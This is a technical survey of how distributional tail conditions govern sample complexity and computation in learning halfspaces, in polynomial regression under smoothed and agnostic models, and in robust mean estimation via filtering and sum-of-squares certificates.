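Sabato, Srebro and Tishby use the tail condition to prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed for classification, whereas every result so far has used it to prove an upper bound.

The hypothesis class is the set of halfspaces through the origin in ℝᵈ with weight vectors of norm at most 1. A predictor w makes a margin error on an example (x, y) if y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ γ, so even a correctly classified example counts as an error if its margin is at most γ. The learner picks any w with the fewest margin errors on the sample. Known bounds give sample sizes of order d/ε² or E‖x‖²/(γ²ε²), and neither is accurate for every distribution.

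Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, combine the two in the margin-adapted dimension. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of E xxᵀ, it is the smallest k for which

λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d ≤ γ²k.

The margin-adapted dimension counts each high-variance direction individually and depends on the rest only through their total variance. For example, let d = 1,001, with variance 1,000 in the first coordinate and 0.001 in each of the others. The dimension and E‖x‖² are both 1,001, but the margin-adapted dimension for γ = 1 is 1.

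Up to logarithmic factors, k/ε² examples are enough for any distribution. An earlier version of the work, *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2010), assumed subgaussian inputs for this upper bound too, but the later proof doesn't need that assumption.

The lower bound is of order k examples, and it holds if x has independent coordinates, possibly after a rotation, and each coordinate has a variance proxy at most a constant times its variance. The proof considers m inputs that some w can label in every possible way with margin γ. A learner given the labels of m/2 of these inputs may do no better than chance on the rest, because every labeling of the rest is still possible. Such labelings exist whenever the m × m matrix of inner products between the inputs has smallest eigenvalue at least mγ². The light tails ensure that a sample of order k inputs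 is spread out enough to meet this condition.

Without tail assumptions, the covariance can be a misleading guide to how many examples a learner needs. Suppose x is 2 or −2 times the first coordinate vector, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. For γ = 1, the learner can classify all such inputs correctly after a single example. Now, with probability one in a billion, replace x by a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by √(10⁹). Every direction gains variance 1, and the margin-adapted dimension rises from 1 to about d/2. But a sample of ordinary size almost never contains one of the new inputs, and these inputs change the error of any predictor by at most one in a billion. The problem is as easy as before, so a lower bound on the order of the margin-adapted dimension can't hold for this distribution.

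Light tails aren't sufficient for the lower bound either. Sabato and colleagues compare two subgaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 1/2 in the others. The label is again the sign of the first coordinate. In one distribution, the coordinates are independent random signs, scaled to these variances, and learning takes on the order of d examples. In the other, x is a vector of random signs half the time, and otherwise has a random sign in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. One input of this latter kind is enough to identify the correct classifier, so seven examples give 99% confidence in any dimension. Both distributions have a variance proxy at most twice the variance in every direction, but only the first has independent coordinates.

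## Learning with noisy labels by fitting polynomials

Finding a nearly optimal halfspace takes on the order of d/ε² examples whatever the distribution of the inputs, because the zero-one loss is bounded. Computing time is the harder problem. A linear program can find a halfspace that labels every example correctly, if one exists. When even the best halfspace makes errors, the learner must also choose which examples to misclassify, and agnostic learning, which requires error at most opt + ε, is intractable in the worst case.

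In *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Kou and Meka start from a theorem of Guruswami and Raghavendra about the Boolean cube, the set of points whose coordinates are all −1 or +1. The theorem states that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels 51% of the examples correctly, even if some halfspace labels 99% correctly. Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, cite strong evidence that the problem stays intractable even if the learner may output another kind of classifier. Assumptions about the input marginal can make the problem tractable.

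### Polynomial regression

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, fitted a polynomial in place of a halfspace. Their algorithm has two steps:

- Among all polynomials p of degree at most D, find one that minimises the average of |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ| over the sample.
- Choose the threshold t between −1 and 1 for which the classifier sign(p(x) − t) makes the fewest errors on the sample.

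The first step is a linear program in the coefficients of p. The method works because, if t is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the classifier mislabels an example (x, y) with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2, so the best t has a training error of at most half the average of |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|.

Now let f be the best classifier in the class, and suppose that some polynomial q of degree D satisfies E|f(x) − q(x)| ≤ ε. The fitted polynomial p does at least as well on the sample as q. Since |f(x) − y| is 2 when f errs and 0 otherwise, the expected average of |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ| is at most

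E|q(x) − y| ≤ E|f(x) − y| + ε = 2 opt + ε.

Halving this gives an expected training error of at most opt + ε/2.

The classifier sign(p(x) − t) is a halfspace in the space with one coordinate for each monomial of degree at most D. There are about d^D such monomials, so with about d^D/ε² examples, the classifier's training error is close to its error on new data. This bounds only the expected error, so to reach confidence 1 − δ, the learner repeats the procedure about log(1/δ)/ε times on fresh data and keeps the classifier that has the lowest error on a separate test set.

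None of these steps uses a tail condition. The tails matter only through the degree D, which is in the exponent. With d = 100, a polynomial has 5,151 coefficients at degree 2, 4.6 million at degree 4 and about 47 trillion at degree 10. Minimising a convex loss over halfspaces takes far less computation, but its guarantees are weaker.

Kalai and colleagues showed that polynomials of degree of order 1/ε⁴ are enough for halfspaces under the uniform distribution on the cube or the sphere, and that some degree depending only on ε is enough under any log-concave distribution. For a fixed ε, the running time is then polynomial in d.

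### Why the tails set the degree

Chebyshev's classical bound limits how large a polynomial can become outside the interval on which it fits. If a polynomial p of degree D stays between −1 and 1 on [−R, R], then |p(x)| ≤ (2|x|/R)^D for |x| ≥ R. A degree-20 polynomial of this kind can reach 137 billion at x = 2R. The interval must therefore be wide enough that inputs outside it are extremely rare, but fitting a polynomial on a wider interval is harder.

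A one-dimensional calculation shows how these two demands trade off. Suppose that P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t^a) and that the target function has slope at most 1. By Jackson's theorem, some polynomial of degree D stays within a constant times R/D of the target on [−R, R]. Outside the interval, integrating the tail as before gives

E (2|X|/R)^(2D) ≤ 2 [(2/R)(2D/a)^(1/a)]^(2D).

With R = 4(2D/a)^(1/a), the bracket equals 1/2, so the region outside the interval contributes an error exponentially small in D. This R grows like D^(1/a), so the error R/D on the interval shrinks like D^(−(1 − 1/a)).

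For subgaussian inputs, where a = 2, the error falls like 1/√D. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires degree 100. For a = 1.1, the error falls like D^(−1/11), and the same accuracy requires degree 10¹¹. For a = 1, the subexponential case, the interval widens as fast as the degree grows, so the error bound does not shrink. Polynomials can still approximate the target, but proving this requires a different argument.

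### Carleman's condition

In 1926, Torsten Carleman gave a condition under which polynomials can approximate every function with a finite mean square. It concerns the growth of the moments of X:

Σ (E X^(2k))^(−1/(2k)) = ∞, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

If the sum diverges, then for every such function and every ε > 0, some polynomial approximates the function with mean squared error below ε. In that case, the moments also determine the distribution of X uniquely.

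For a density proportional to exp(−|x|^a), the 2k-th moment is Γ((2k + 1)/a)/Γ(1/a), and its 2k-th root grows like k^(1/a). Carleman's sum then behaves like the sum of k^(−1/a), which diverges for a ≥ 1 and converges for a < 1, so the subexponential condition is the weakest in this family under which Carleman's theorem applies.

Carleman's condition is only sufficient in general, but for these densities polynomials do fail when a < 1. Take a = 1/2, so the density is exp(−√|x|)/4, and let h(x) = cos(√|x|). Substituting x = u² shows that E h(X)X^j = 0 for every whole number j ≥ 0, so h is uncorrelated with every polynomial, and its best polynomial approximation of any degree is zero.

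Halfspaces fail too. Let f equal +1 above π²/4 ≈ 2.47 and −1 below. Since |h| ≤ 1, every polynomial p satisfies

E|f(X) − p(X)| ≥ |E (f(X) − p(X)) h(X)| = |E f(X)h(X)| ≈ 0.27.

Polynomial regression therefore has no guarantee for this f at small ε, even with unlimited data. This is a limit of the method only, because in one dimension a learner can find the best threshold by sorting the inputs and trying each gap between them.

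### Log-concave inputs

How fast Carleman's sum diverges affects the degree of the polynomial. *Learning Halfspaces Under Log-Concave Densities* (Kane, Klivans and Meka, 2013) uses this rate to extend polynomial regression from one halfspace to any function of m halfspaces, such as their intersection, which labels a point +1 only if all m halfspaces do. For fixed m and ε, the algorithm runs in polynomial time on any log-concave input distribution. Nobody had done this before, even for two halfspaces with noiseless labels.

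One of the paper's two proofs compares the input distribution with any other distribution that has the same first 2k moments. Let β_k be the sum of the first k terms of Carleman's series. The characteristic functions of the two distributions then differ by at most δ at all frequencies up to 1/δ, where δ is of order β_k^(−1/4). This sum grows at least like √k for subgaussian inputs and at least like log k for subexponential ones. With moments at the limits K√p and Kp for K = 1, the first million terms add up to about 1,400 and 7, respectively. Reaching a given δ therefore takes a k of order δ^(−8) for subgaussian inputs, but exp(δ^(−4)), up to constants in the exponent, for subexponential ones. The printed theorem has an exponent of 4 instead of 8 in the subgaussian case, but the bounds in its proof give 8. A duality argument turns the comparison of distributions into polynomials that lie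 above and below the classifier.

Their other proof shows where the exponential comes from in a different way. Call a function c-smooth if its j-th derivative in any direction is at most c^j for every j. The Taylor polynomial of degree D then has an error of at most (c|x|)^(D+1)/(D + 1)!. In one dimension, the moment bounds limit the average of this error to

- (ecK/√(D + 1))^(D+1) for subgaussian inputs,
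- (ecK)^(D+1) for subexponential inputs.

For subgaussian inputs, this becomes small for any c once D exceeds a multiple of (cK)². For subexponential inputs, it becomes small only if c < 1/(eK), and a function with c that small varies too slowly to approximate the jump at the boundary of a halfspace. Kane and colleagues solved this problem by raising a slowly varying bump to a high power N to make it narrow, then averaging the classifier against it. N is of order m⁴/ε⁴, and the degree of the approximating polynomial doubles each time N increases by one, so the degree is exp(O(m⁴/ε⁴)).

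Both proofs need the inputs to be anticoncentrated, so that few lie close to the boundary of any halfspace. Log-concave distributions have this property because the density of every projection with variance one is below a universal constant. For other subexponential inputs, Kane and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs themselves. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, no projection of the noisy inputs has a density above 0.4/σ.

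### Smoothed learning

Chandrasekaran and colleagues left the inputs alone and relaxed the goal instead. In smoothed agnostic learning, the learner must reach error at most opt_σ + ε, where

opt_σ = inf_f P(f(x + σz) ≠ y),

z is a standard Gaussian vector independent of the data, and f ranges over the class. The learner trains on the original inputs and its classifier labels the original inputs. Only the classifiers it competes with have to cope with noise. At σ = 0 this is ordinary agnostic learning. As σ grows, the competitors' predictions depend less and less on the input, so they become easier to match.

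For a halfspace, the noise matters only near the boundary. An input at distance m from the boundary crosses it with probability P(Z > m/σ), where Z is a standard Gaussian. If no input lies within 3σ of the boundary, noise raises the halfspace's error by at most 0.14 percentage points. Smoothed learning therefore covers the older problem of learning with a margin, in which the competitors must remain correct after any small shift of the input.

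Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered classifiers that depend only on the projection of x onto an unknown k-dimensional subspace. They also required the decision boundary to have bounded Gaussian surface area Γ, which is its area weighted by the Gaussian density. For strictly subexponential inputs, which include subgaussian ones, their algorithm needs d^poly(kΓ/(σε)) examples, where poly is a polynomial that depends only on the tail exponent. If all inputs lie in the unit ball, k replaces d as the base. The problem remained open for subexponential inputs in general.

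Koehler and Wu solved it in December 2025 and removed the surface-area condition. For a fixed tail scale and failure probability, and up to a factor of 1/ε², their sample sizes are

- d^poly(k log(1/ε)/σ²) for strictly subexponential inputs,
- d^exp(k log(1/ε)/σ) for subexponential inputs, up to constant and logarithmic factors in the inner exponent.

The surface-area condition was unnecessary because we can average over the noise before approximating by a polynomial. Let F(x) = E_z f(x + σz), where z is the noise. By Jensen's inequality, E|F(x) − y| is at most E|f(x + σz) − y|, which equals 2 opt_σ for the best f. A polynomial close to F is therefore good enough for polynomial regression, and F is smooth even if f has a very irregular boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had instead approximated f(x + σz) itself, using a separate polynomial for each value of z.

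Koehler and Wu also improved how the degree depends on ε. The earlier degree grew like a power of 1/ε, but theirs is of order (log(1/ε) + k log(1/σ))/σ² for subgaussian inputs. For strictly subexponential inputs with tail exponent 1 + g, the degree is roughly this quantity raised to the power (1 + 1/g)/2. That power is 1 at g = 1 and 5.5 at g = 0.1. For subexponential inputs, the degree is (k^k/(εσ^k))^(O(1/σ)).

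If we set the hidden constants to one and take k = 1 and ε = 0.1, these formulas compare as follows.

| Noise level σ | Degree, subgaussian | Degree, subexponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 460 | 10²⁰ |

In 100 dimensions, even a polynomial of degree 12 has about 4 × 10¹⁵ coefficients. The theorems prove that polynomial time is possible for fixed k, ε and σ, but they do not give a practical algorithm.

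### The Fourier argument

In one dimension, Koehler and Wu's proof starts from the best approximation p to F, in mean square, among polynomials of degree at most D. Let r = F − p be the residual and ‖r‖² = E r(X)². Because p is the best approximation, E r(X)X^j = 0 for every j ≤ D. Define

φ(ξ) = E r(X) exp(−iξX).

The j-th derivative of φ at 0 is a constant times E r(X)X^j, so φ and its first D derivatives all vanish there.

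Now write F as a mixture of waves, F(x) = ∫ c(ξ) exp(iξx) dξ. (F may first need truncating far from the origin, which costs little when the tails are light.) Since r is orthogonal to p,

‖r‖² = E r(X)F(X) = ∫ c(ξ) φ(−ξ) dξ.

The proof splits this integral at a cutoff frequency Ω. Above the cutoff, |φ| is at most ‖r‖, and c is tiny because averaging over the noise multiplies it by exp(−σ²ξ²/2). For fixed σ, a cutoff of order √(log(1/ε))/σ is enough. Below the cutoff, φ should be tiny because so many of its derivatives vanish at 0. How far from 0 this holds depends on the tails of X.

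For subgaussian inputs, φ(ξ) is finite for every complex ξ and grows no faster than exp(cK²|ξ|²) for some constant c. The function φ(ξ)/ξ^D has no singularity at 0, so the maximum modulus principle bounds its absolute value at any point by its maximum on a larger circle centered at 0. Choosing the radius to minimize this bound shows that φ is exponentially small in D for all |ξ| ≤ Ω, provided D exceeds a constant multiple of K²Ω².

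For subexponential inputs, the exponential moments guarantee that φ is finite only in a strip, where the imaginary part of ξ is less than 1/K in absolute value. Its Taylor series at 0 may diverge at a distance of 1/K, so circles are no use for larger frequencies. Koehler and Wu instead map the strip onto a disc with the hyperbolic tangent and apply the maximum modulus principle there. For real ξ this gives

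|φ(ξ)| ≤ e‖r‖ tanh(πK|ξ|/4)^D,

where K is the smallest number with E exp(2|X|/K) ≤ e². For large s, tanh(s) falls short of 1 by only about 2 exp(−2s), so D must be exponential in KΩ.

The gap can be computed exactly for two input distributions with variance one when the wave exp(iΩx) is approximated by a polynomial of degree at most D. For a standard Gaussian input, expanding the wave in Hermite polynomials shows that the smallest mean squared error equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean Ω² exceeds D. For the hyperbolic secant density 1/(2 cosh(πx/2)), whose tails fall like exp(−π|x|/2), the corresponding expansion gives a smallest root-mean-square error of tanh(Ω)^(D+1). The table shows the degree needed for a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

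| Frequency Ω | Gaussian inputs | Hyperbolic secant inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 62 |
| 4 | 26 | 3,431 |
| 8 | 83 | 10 million |

The tail condition hardly matters for low-frequency waves, but it becomes decisive as the frequency Ω rises, because the polynomial degree grows like Ω² for Gaussian inputs and like exp(2Ω) for the other inputs.

In one dimension, the argument gives a slightly better degree bound than the theorem states. With a cutoff of order √(log(1/ε))/σ, the degree for subexponential inputs is exponential in √(log(1/ε))/σ, whereas the theorem's exponent has log(1/ε) without the square root.

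### Smoother targets and tight rates

The same method works for other targets once we know which frequencies they contain. Koehler and Wu applied it to networks with one hidden layer that average the outputs of several units. Each unit applies a fixed function, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−t)) or the ReLU max(0, t), to a projection of the input.

| Target | Cutoff frequency | Degree, subgaussian | Degree, subexponential |
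| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sigmoid network | log(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) | a power of 1/ε |
| ReLU network | 1/ε | 1/ε² | exp(O(1/ε)) |

The sigmoid is smooth enough to have almost no high frequencies, so even subexponential inputs require only a power of 1/ε. The ReLU has a corner at zero, so its high frequencies decay slowly.

The degrees for general smooth functions of one variable are close to the best possible. If the j-th derivative of the target is bounded, the error under a density proportional to exp(−|x|^a), with a > 1, falls with the degree D like D^(−j(1 − 1/a)). For j = 1, this is the rate from the interval argument. Under a Laplace distribution, the error falls only like 1/(log D)^j. Koehler and Wu match both rates up to logarithmic factors for all distributions with the corresponding tails, and cite earlier work showing that neither rate can be improved in general.

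Some subexponential distributions are much easier than the Laplace distribution. For a one-sided exponential variable X, the error falls at least as fast as D^(−j/2). This is because X = U² for a subgaussian variable U, so a polynomial of degree D in X is a polynomial of degree 2D in U. The exponential gap in degree is therefore a worst case over subexponential inputs.

There is also evidence that no other algorithm learns waves much better than polynomial regression. On the Boolean cube, the product of s coordinates equals, up to sign, a cosine or sine of (π/2) times their sum. Along the direction of that sum, the wave has frequency π√s/2. Uniform inputs on the cube are subgaussian, so polynomial regression needs a degree of at most order s. Every polynomial of degree below s is uncorrelated with the product, so order s is also necessary. Many cryptographers and learning theorists conjecture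 that no algorithm can find the s coordinates from noisy labels in time d^(o(s)), which would make polynomial regression optimal up to a constant in the exponent. For Gaussian inputs, the presumed hardness of learning with errors, a lattice problem, leads to nearly the same conclusion.

The sample sizes for smoothed learning have no matching lower bound of this kind. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a partial one for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages. Over subgaussian inputs, such an algorithm may need d^Ω(min(k, Γ)) queries, so these algorithms cannot avoid some exponential dependence on k or Γ. A method other than polynomial regression might still handle subexponential inputs with far fewer examples.

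### Why light tails alone do not help

A tail condition does not make agnostic learning easier unless something also fixes the scale of the problem. Dividing every input from any hard distribution on the Boolean cube by √d gives inputs of length 1, so their subgaussian norm is at most 1.2 in any dimension. But each halfspace becomes another halfspace with the same labels, so the learning problem is exactly as hard as before.

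Smoothing also needs a tail condition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that if the inputs can be arbitrarily large, noise of a fixed size has a negligible effect on them, and the problem reverts to ordinary agnostic learning. The two assumptions work together because the guarantee depends on the ratio K/σ, which stays the same when the inputs and the noise are rescaled together.

Anticoncentration can take the place of smoothing. Suppose every projection of x onto a unit vector has density at most C. For a halfspace, the probability that noise of size σ changes the label is at most

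∫ C · P(Z > |m|/σ) dm = 2Cσ/√(2π) ≈ 0.8Cσ,

where m is the signed distance from the boundary. Hence opt_σ ≤ opt + 0.8Cσ, and a learner that competes with opt_σ for σ = ε/C also solves the ordinary agnostic problem, with an error of at most opt + 1.8ε. For a function of k halfspaces, the extra term is at most k times as large. In this way, Chandrasekaran and colleagues learn any function of k halfspaces from d^poly(k/ε) examples when the inputs are subgaussian and anticoncentrated. The best earlier bound was doubly exponential in k.

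Koehler and Wu's degree bounds carry over in the same way. For one halfspace, setting σ proportional to ε gives a degree of order log(1/ε)/ε² for subgaussian anticoncentrated inputs. For log-concave inputs, the same choice gives degree exp(O(log(1/ε)/ε)), which improves on the 2^(O(1/ε²)) that Kane and colleagues reported in 2013 as the best known.

Neither remedy suits discrete inputs. Distributions on the cube are not anticoncentrated, because the projection onto a coordinate axis takes only two values, and Gaussian noise moves points off the cube. In November 2025, Kou and Meka therefore replaced the Gaussian noise with random bit flips. Each coordinate of a competitor's input changes sign independently with probability σ, and the learner must reach error opt_σ + ε, where opt_σ is now defined with these flips. The flips reduce the accuracy of a halfspace that copies one coordinate by at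 most σ, but they can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote much more when its coordinates are almost evenly split.

For strictly subexponential inputs with scale K, their algorithm learns a single halfspace in time polynomial in d when K, g, σ and ε are fixed. Fixing K is restrictive here because inputs on the cube have length √d, and shrinking them would take them off the cube. For example, if all coordinates are always equal, K grows like √d and the guarantee is no longer polynomial in d.

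The proof again approximates a smoothed classifier by a polynomial. If no weight of the halfspace dominates, the combined contribution of the flipped coordinates is nearly Gaussian, and the construction of Chandrasekaran and colleagues applies. Otherwise, Kou and Meka sort the weights by size and treat the largest ones separately. Any function of H coordinates on the cube is exactly a polynomial of degree at most H, so a bounded number of large weights can be handled with bounded degree. The remaining weights either behave like Gaussian noise or are too small to matter.

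For subgaussian inputs, the degree in their theorem is of order (K log(1/ε)/(ε√σ))⁴⁸, up to a constant inside the bracket. They leave open whether weaker tails would suffice on the cube, and also the case of several halfspaces, which may rank the coordinates differently, so that no single set of large weights works for all of them.

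## Estimating a mean when some inputs are corrupted

Every guarantee so far assumes that the whole sample comes from D. Now suppose an adversary inspects the sample and replaces up to a fraction η of the inputs with arbitrary vectors, called outliers. The learner sees only the altered sample and must estimate the mean of D. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls this the strong contamination model. A single distant outlier can move the sample average far from the mean of D. Better estimators exist, but in general their error does not vanish as n grows, and the tails of D determine how small it can be.

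### How far a rare event can move an average

Let A be an event of probability η, and let 1_A be 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. Setting a variable X to zero on A changes its mean by E[X·1_A]. To bound this shift, let ψ be an increasing convex function with ψ(0) = 0 and E ψ(|X|/K) ≤ 1. By Jensen's inequality,

ψ(E[|X|/K given A]) ≤ E[ψ(|X|/K) given A] ≤ E ψ(|X|/K)/η ≤ 1/η.

Applying the inverse of ψ and multiplying by Kη gives

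|E[X·1_A]| ≤ Kη ψ⁻¹(1/η).

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) uses a bound of this form for general ψ. The conditions from earlier sections correspond to the following choices of ψ.

| Condition on X | ψ(x) | Bound on the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| subgaussian norm K | exp(x²) − 1 | Kη√log(1 + 1/η) |
| subexponential norm K | exp(x) − 1 | Kη log(1 + 1/η) |
| m-th absolute moment at most K^m | x^m | Kη^(1−1/m) |
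| second moment at most K² | x² | K√η |

Examples show that these orders are correct. For a standard Gaussian, the largest 1% of values, those above 2.33, contribute 0.027 to the mean. For an exponential variable with mean one, the largest fraction η of values contributes η(1 + log(1/η)), which is 0.056 at η = 1%. A variable that equals 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise has second moment one, and the rare value contributes 0.1. At η = 0.01%, the shifts are 0.0004, 0.001 and 0.01, where the third variable now equals 100 with probability 0.01%, so light tails help more when corruption is rarer.

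These shifts limit the accuracy of every estimator. Let X′ equal zero on A and X elsewhere. X′ satisfies the same tail condition as X because |X′| never exceeds |X|. An adversary who receives a sample of X can replace the points in A, about ηn of them, with zeros. The result has the same distribution as an uncorrupted sample of X′. No estimator can tell the two cases apart, so in one of them its error is at least half the difference between the means, however large n is.

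In one dimension, the trimmed mean matches this limit up to a constant factor and sampling error. It discards the 2ηn largest and 2ηn smallest points and averages the rest. Each surviving outlier has at least ηn genuine points above it and ηn below it, so the outliers can't shift the average further than those genuine points could. If the inputs are exactly Gaussian, the median does slightly better, with an error of order η.

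### Why many dimensions are harder

The lemma applies to every projection ⟨x, v⟩, so the best possible error in Euclidean distance has the same order in any dimension. *Resilience* (2017) shows that the mean can be estimated robustly if removing any small subset of the genuine points moves their mean only slightly, but its general algorithm takes exponential time. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another exponential-time method, which computes a trimmed mean in each direction of a finite net and combines the results with a linear program. It needs only about d/η² inputs, but with the earlier net of 9^d directions it computes about 10⁹⁵ trimmed means when d = 100.

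Faster methods tend to have an error larger by a factor of √d. The median of each coordinate is off by about η, so the total error over d coordinates is about η√d. Discarding unusually long inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian with d = 10,000, so their lengths are close to 100, and the adversary places 1% of the points at distance 100 from the origin in a single direction. None of these outliers is unusually long, but together they move the average by 1, about 37 times the Gaussian shift of 0.027.

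### Filtering

The same outliers raise the variance along v from 1 to about 100. In general, a fraction η of outliers can move the average by δ along v only if their projections onto v average about δ/η. Such projections add at least about η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance along v. An algorithm can easily find the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix.

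Suppose that D has covariance I and that the top eigenvalue of the altered sample's covariance is 1 + λ. The adversary could also have lowered the variance along v by removing genuine points. For subgaussian inputs, ⟨x, v⟩² is subexponential, so by the lemma this lowers the variance by at most the order of η log(1/η). The outliers can add back that much without being noticeable, so δ²/η is at most of order λ + η log(1/η), and hence δ is at most of order

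√(ηλ) + η√log(1/η).

If λ is no larger than about η log(1/η), the average of the altered sample already has the best possible order of error. Otherwise, the filter projects all points onto the top eigenvector and removes those beyond a threshold. It chooses the threshold so that several times more points lie beyond it than the tail bound allows, which means at least two thirds of the removed points are outliers. The filter then recomputes the covariance and repeats until no direction has excess variance.

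Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a randomised filter that requires no formula for the tail. It takes the ηn points farthest from the sample mean along the top eigenvector and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance. On average, this removes at least as many outliers as genuine points. Every round removes at least one point. In experiments on real data with planted outliers, a few rounds were usually enough.

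When the inputs have covariance I, this approach runs in polynomial time and reaches error η√log(1/η) for subgaussian inputs and η log(1/η) for subexponential ones, up to constants. A linear change of coordinates reduces any other known covariance to this case.

### What knowing the covariance adds

If the learner knows only that the variance in every direction is at most 1, outliers have more room to hide. Suppose the genuine inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/2 along v, and the adversary places 1% of the points 7 units away in that direction. The total variance along v is then about 0.98, so the filter finds nothing unusual, but the average has moved by 0.07. In general, filtering by variance gives an error of order √η here, no better than for inputs with heavy tails. (If heavy tails are the concern, *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) runs such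 a filter on the block averages of median-of-means to get near-subgaussian confidence.)

The fourth moment along v reveals these outliers. It should be 0.75, but the outliers add 0.01 × 7⁴ ≈ 24. More generally, if the m-th moment of the points is at most B^m in every direction, the lemma bounds the shift by Bη^(1−1/m). For subgaussian inputs, B is of order √m, and choosing m near 2 log(1/η) recovers the error η√log(1/η).

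The hard part is finding the direction with the largest m-th moment. For m = 2, this direction is an eigenvector. For m = 4, even approximating the largest moment within a constant factor takes more than polynomial time for general distributions, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

A sum-of-squares certificate proves a bound on the moments in all directions at once. For inputs with mean zero and even m, the bound states that the polynomial

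B^m‖v‖^m − E⟨x, v⟩^m

is nonnegative for every v. A certificate writes this polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials in v, which makes its nonnegativity obvious. If the coordinates of x are independent random signs, for instance, then

3‖v‖⁴ − E⟨x, v⟩⁴ = 2 Σ (vᵢ²)²,

so the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction of unit length.

An algorithm can search for certificates. Let z(v) list all the monomials of degree m/2. Every sum of squares of the right degree has the form z(v)ᵀQz(v), where Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of Q. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, which a computer can solve to high accuracy in time polynomial in its size. With d = 100 and m = 4, Q has 5,050 rows. However, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a true moment bound may have no certificate.

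An estimator can search for a set of n points that differs from the altered sample in at most ηn points and whose moments have a certificate, then return the mean of that set. For large enough n, the genuine sample is one such set. Any other candidate shares at least a fraction 1 − 2η of its points with the genuine sample. By the lemma, the remaining points shift either mean by at most order Bη^(1−1/m) in any direction, so the two means are close even if the candidate still contains outliers.

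Trying every candidate set would take exponential time. But each step of the argument above is a low-degree sum-of-squares proof, so the argument also applies to a pseudoexpectation, which is easier to find. A pseudoexpectation is a linear map that assigns a number to every polynomial up to some degree, giving 1 to the constant polynomial 1 and a nonnegative number to every square. Averaging over an actual collection of candidates defines a pseudoexpectation, but some pseudoexpectations don't correspond to any actual collection. A semidefinite program finds a pseudoexpectation over candidates, and the estimate is the value this pseudoexpectation assigns to the candidate's mean.

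Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li used this approach in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* (2017) to get error η^(1−1/m) in time d^(O(m²)), provided the inputs have certificates. At the time, it was mostly unknown which distributions have them.

### Every subgaussian distribution has certificates

Researchers first found certificates for subgaussian distributions with independent coordinates or spherical symmetry. Kothari and Steinhardt added distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of every smooth function f(x) by a constant times E‖∇f(x)‖². In 2017 they asked whether all subgaussian distributions have certificates, even for the fourth moment. Many specialists expected the answer to be no.

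Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, proved that the answer is yes. There is a universal constant C such that, if x has mean zero and every projection satisfies the subgaussian moment bound with scale s, then

(Cs√m)^m‖v‖^m − E⟨x, v⟩^m

is a sum of squares for every even m, in every dimension. Apart from the constant, the certified bound is as good as the true one.

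The proof shows that certificates exist without constructing them. By duality, a missing certificate would imply a pseudoexpectation Ẽ for which Ẽ of the polynomial above is negative. To rule this out, Diakonikolas and colleagues replace E⟨x, v⟩^m by an average over a large sample and bound the expected maximum, over all Ẽ, of the ratio

Ẽ[(1/n) Σ ⟨xᵢ, v⟩^m] / Ẽ‖v‖^m.

A theorem of Michel Talagrand handles maxima of linear functions. For any set T of vectors, the expected maximum of ⟨t, Y⟩ over T is at most a constant times s times its value for a standard Gaussian vector, if Y is subgaussian with mean zero and scale s. The theorem fails for quadratic functions, let alone m-th powers. But by Hölder's inequality,

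(Σ aᵢ^m)^(1/m) = max Σ aᵢbᵢ, over all b with Σ |bᵢ|^(m/(m−1)) ≤ 1,

and the right side is linear in a. A version of this identity for pseudoexpectations turns the ratio into the m-th power of a maximum of linear functions of the sample. Talagrand's theorem then allows Gaussian inputs to replace the original ones. Gaussian inputs have certificates because their m-th moment in direction v is just a multiple of ‖v‖^m.

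### Learning tasks and their cost

Several algorithms used tail conditions only through certificates, so the theorem extended them to all subgaussian inputs. The table omits constants and powers of m.

| Task | Best possible | Earlier efficient algorithms | With certificates of degree m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mean, fraction η of outliers | η√log(1/η) | √η | η^(1−1/m) |
| mean, only a fraction α < 1/2 genuine | √log(1/α) | 1/√α | α^(−1/m) |
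| distance needed between k clusters | √log k | a fixed power of k | k^(O(1/m)) |
| covariance, relative error | about η | none in general | η^(1−2/m) |
| linear regression weights | about η | none in general | η^(1−2/m) |

In the second task, most of the inputs are outliers, so the algorithm returns a list of about 1/α candidates, one of which is close to the mean. The clustering result is new even without outliers. The last two tasks need inputs that are still subgaussian, with a moderate constant, after a linear change of coordinates makes them isotropic. "None in general" means that the error of every earlier efficient algorithm grew with the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest.

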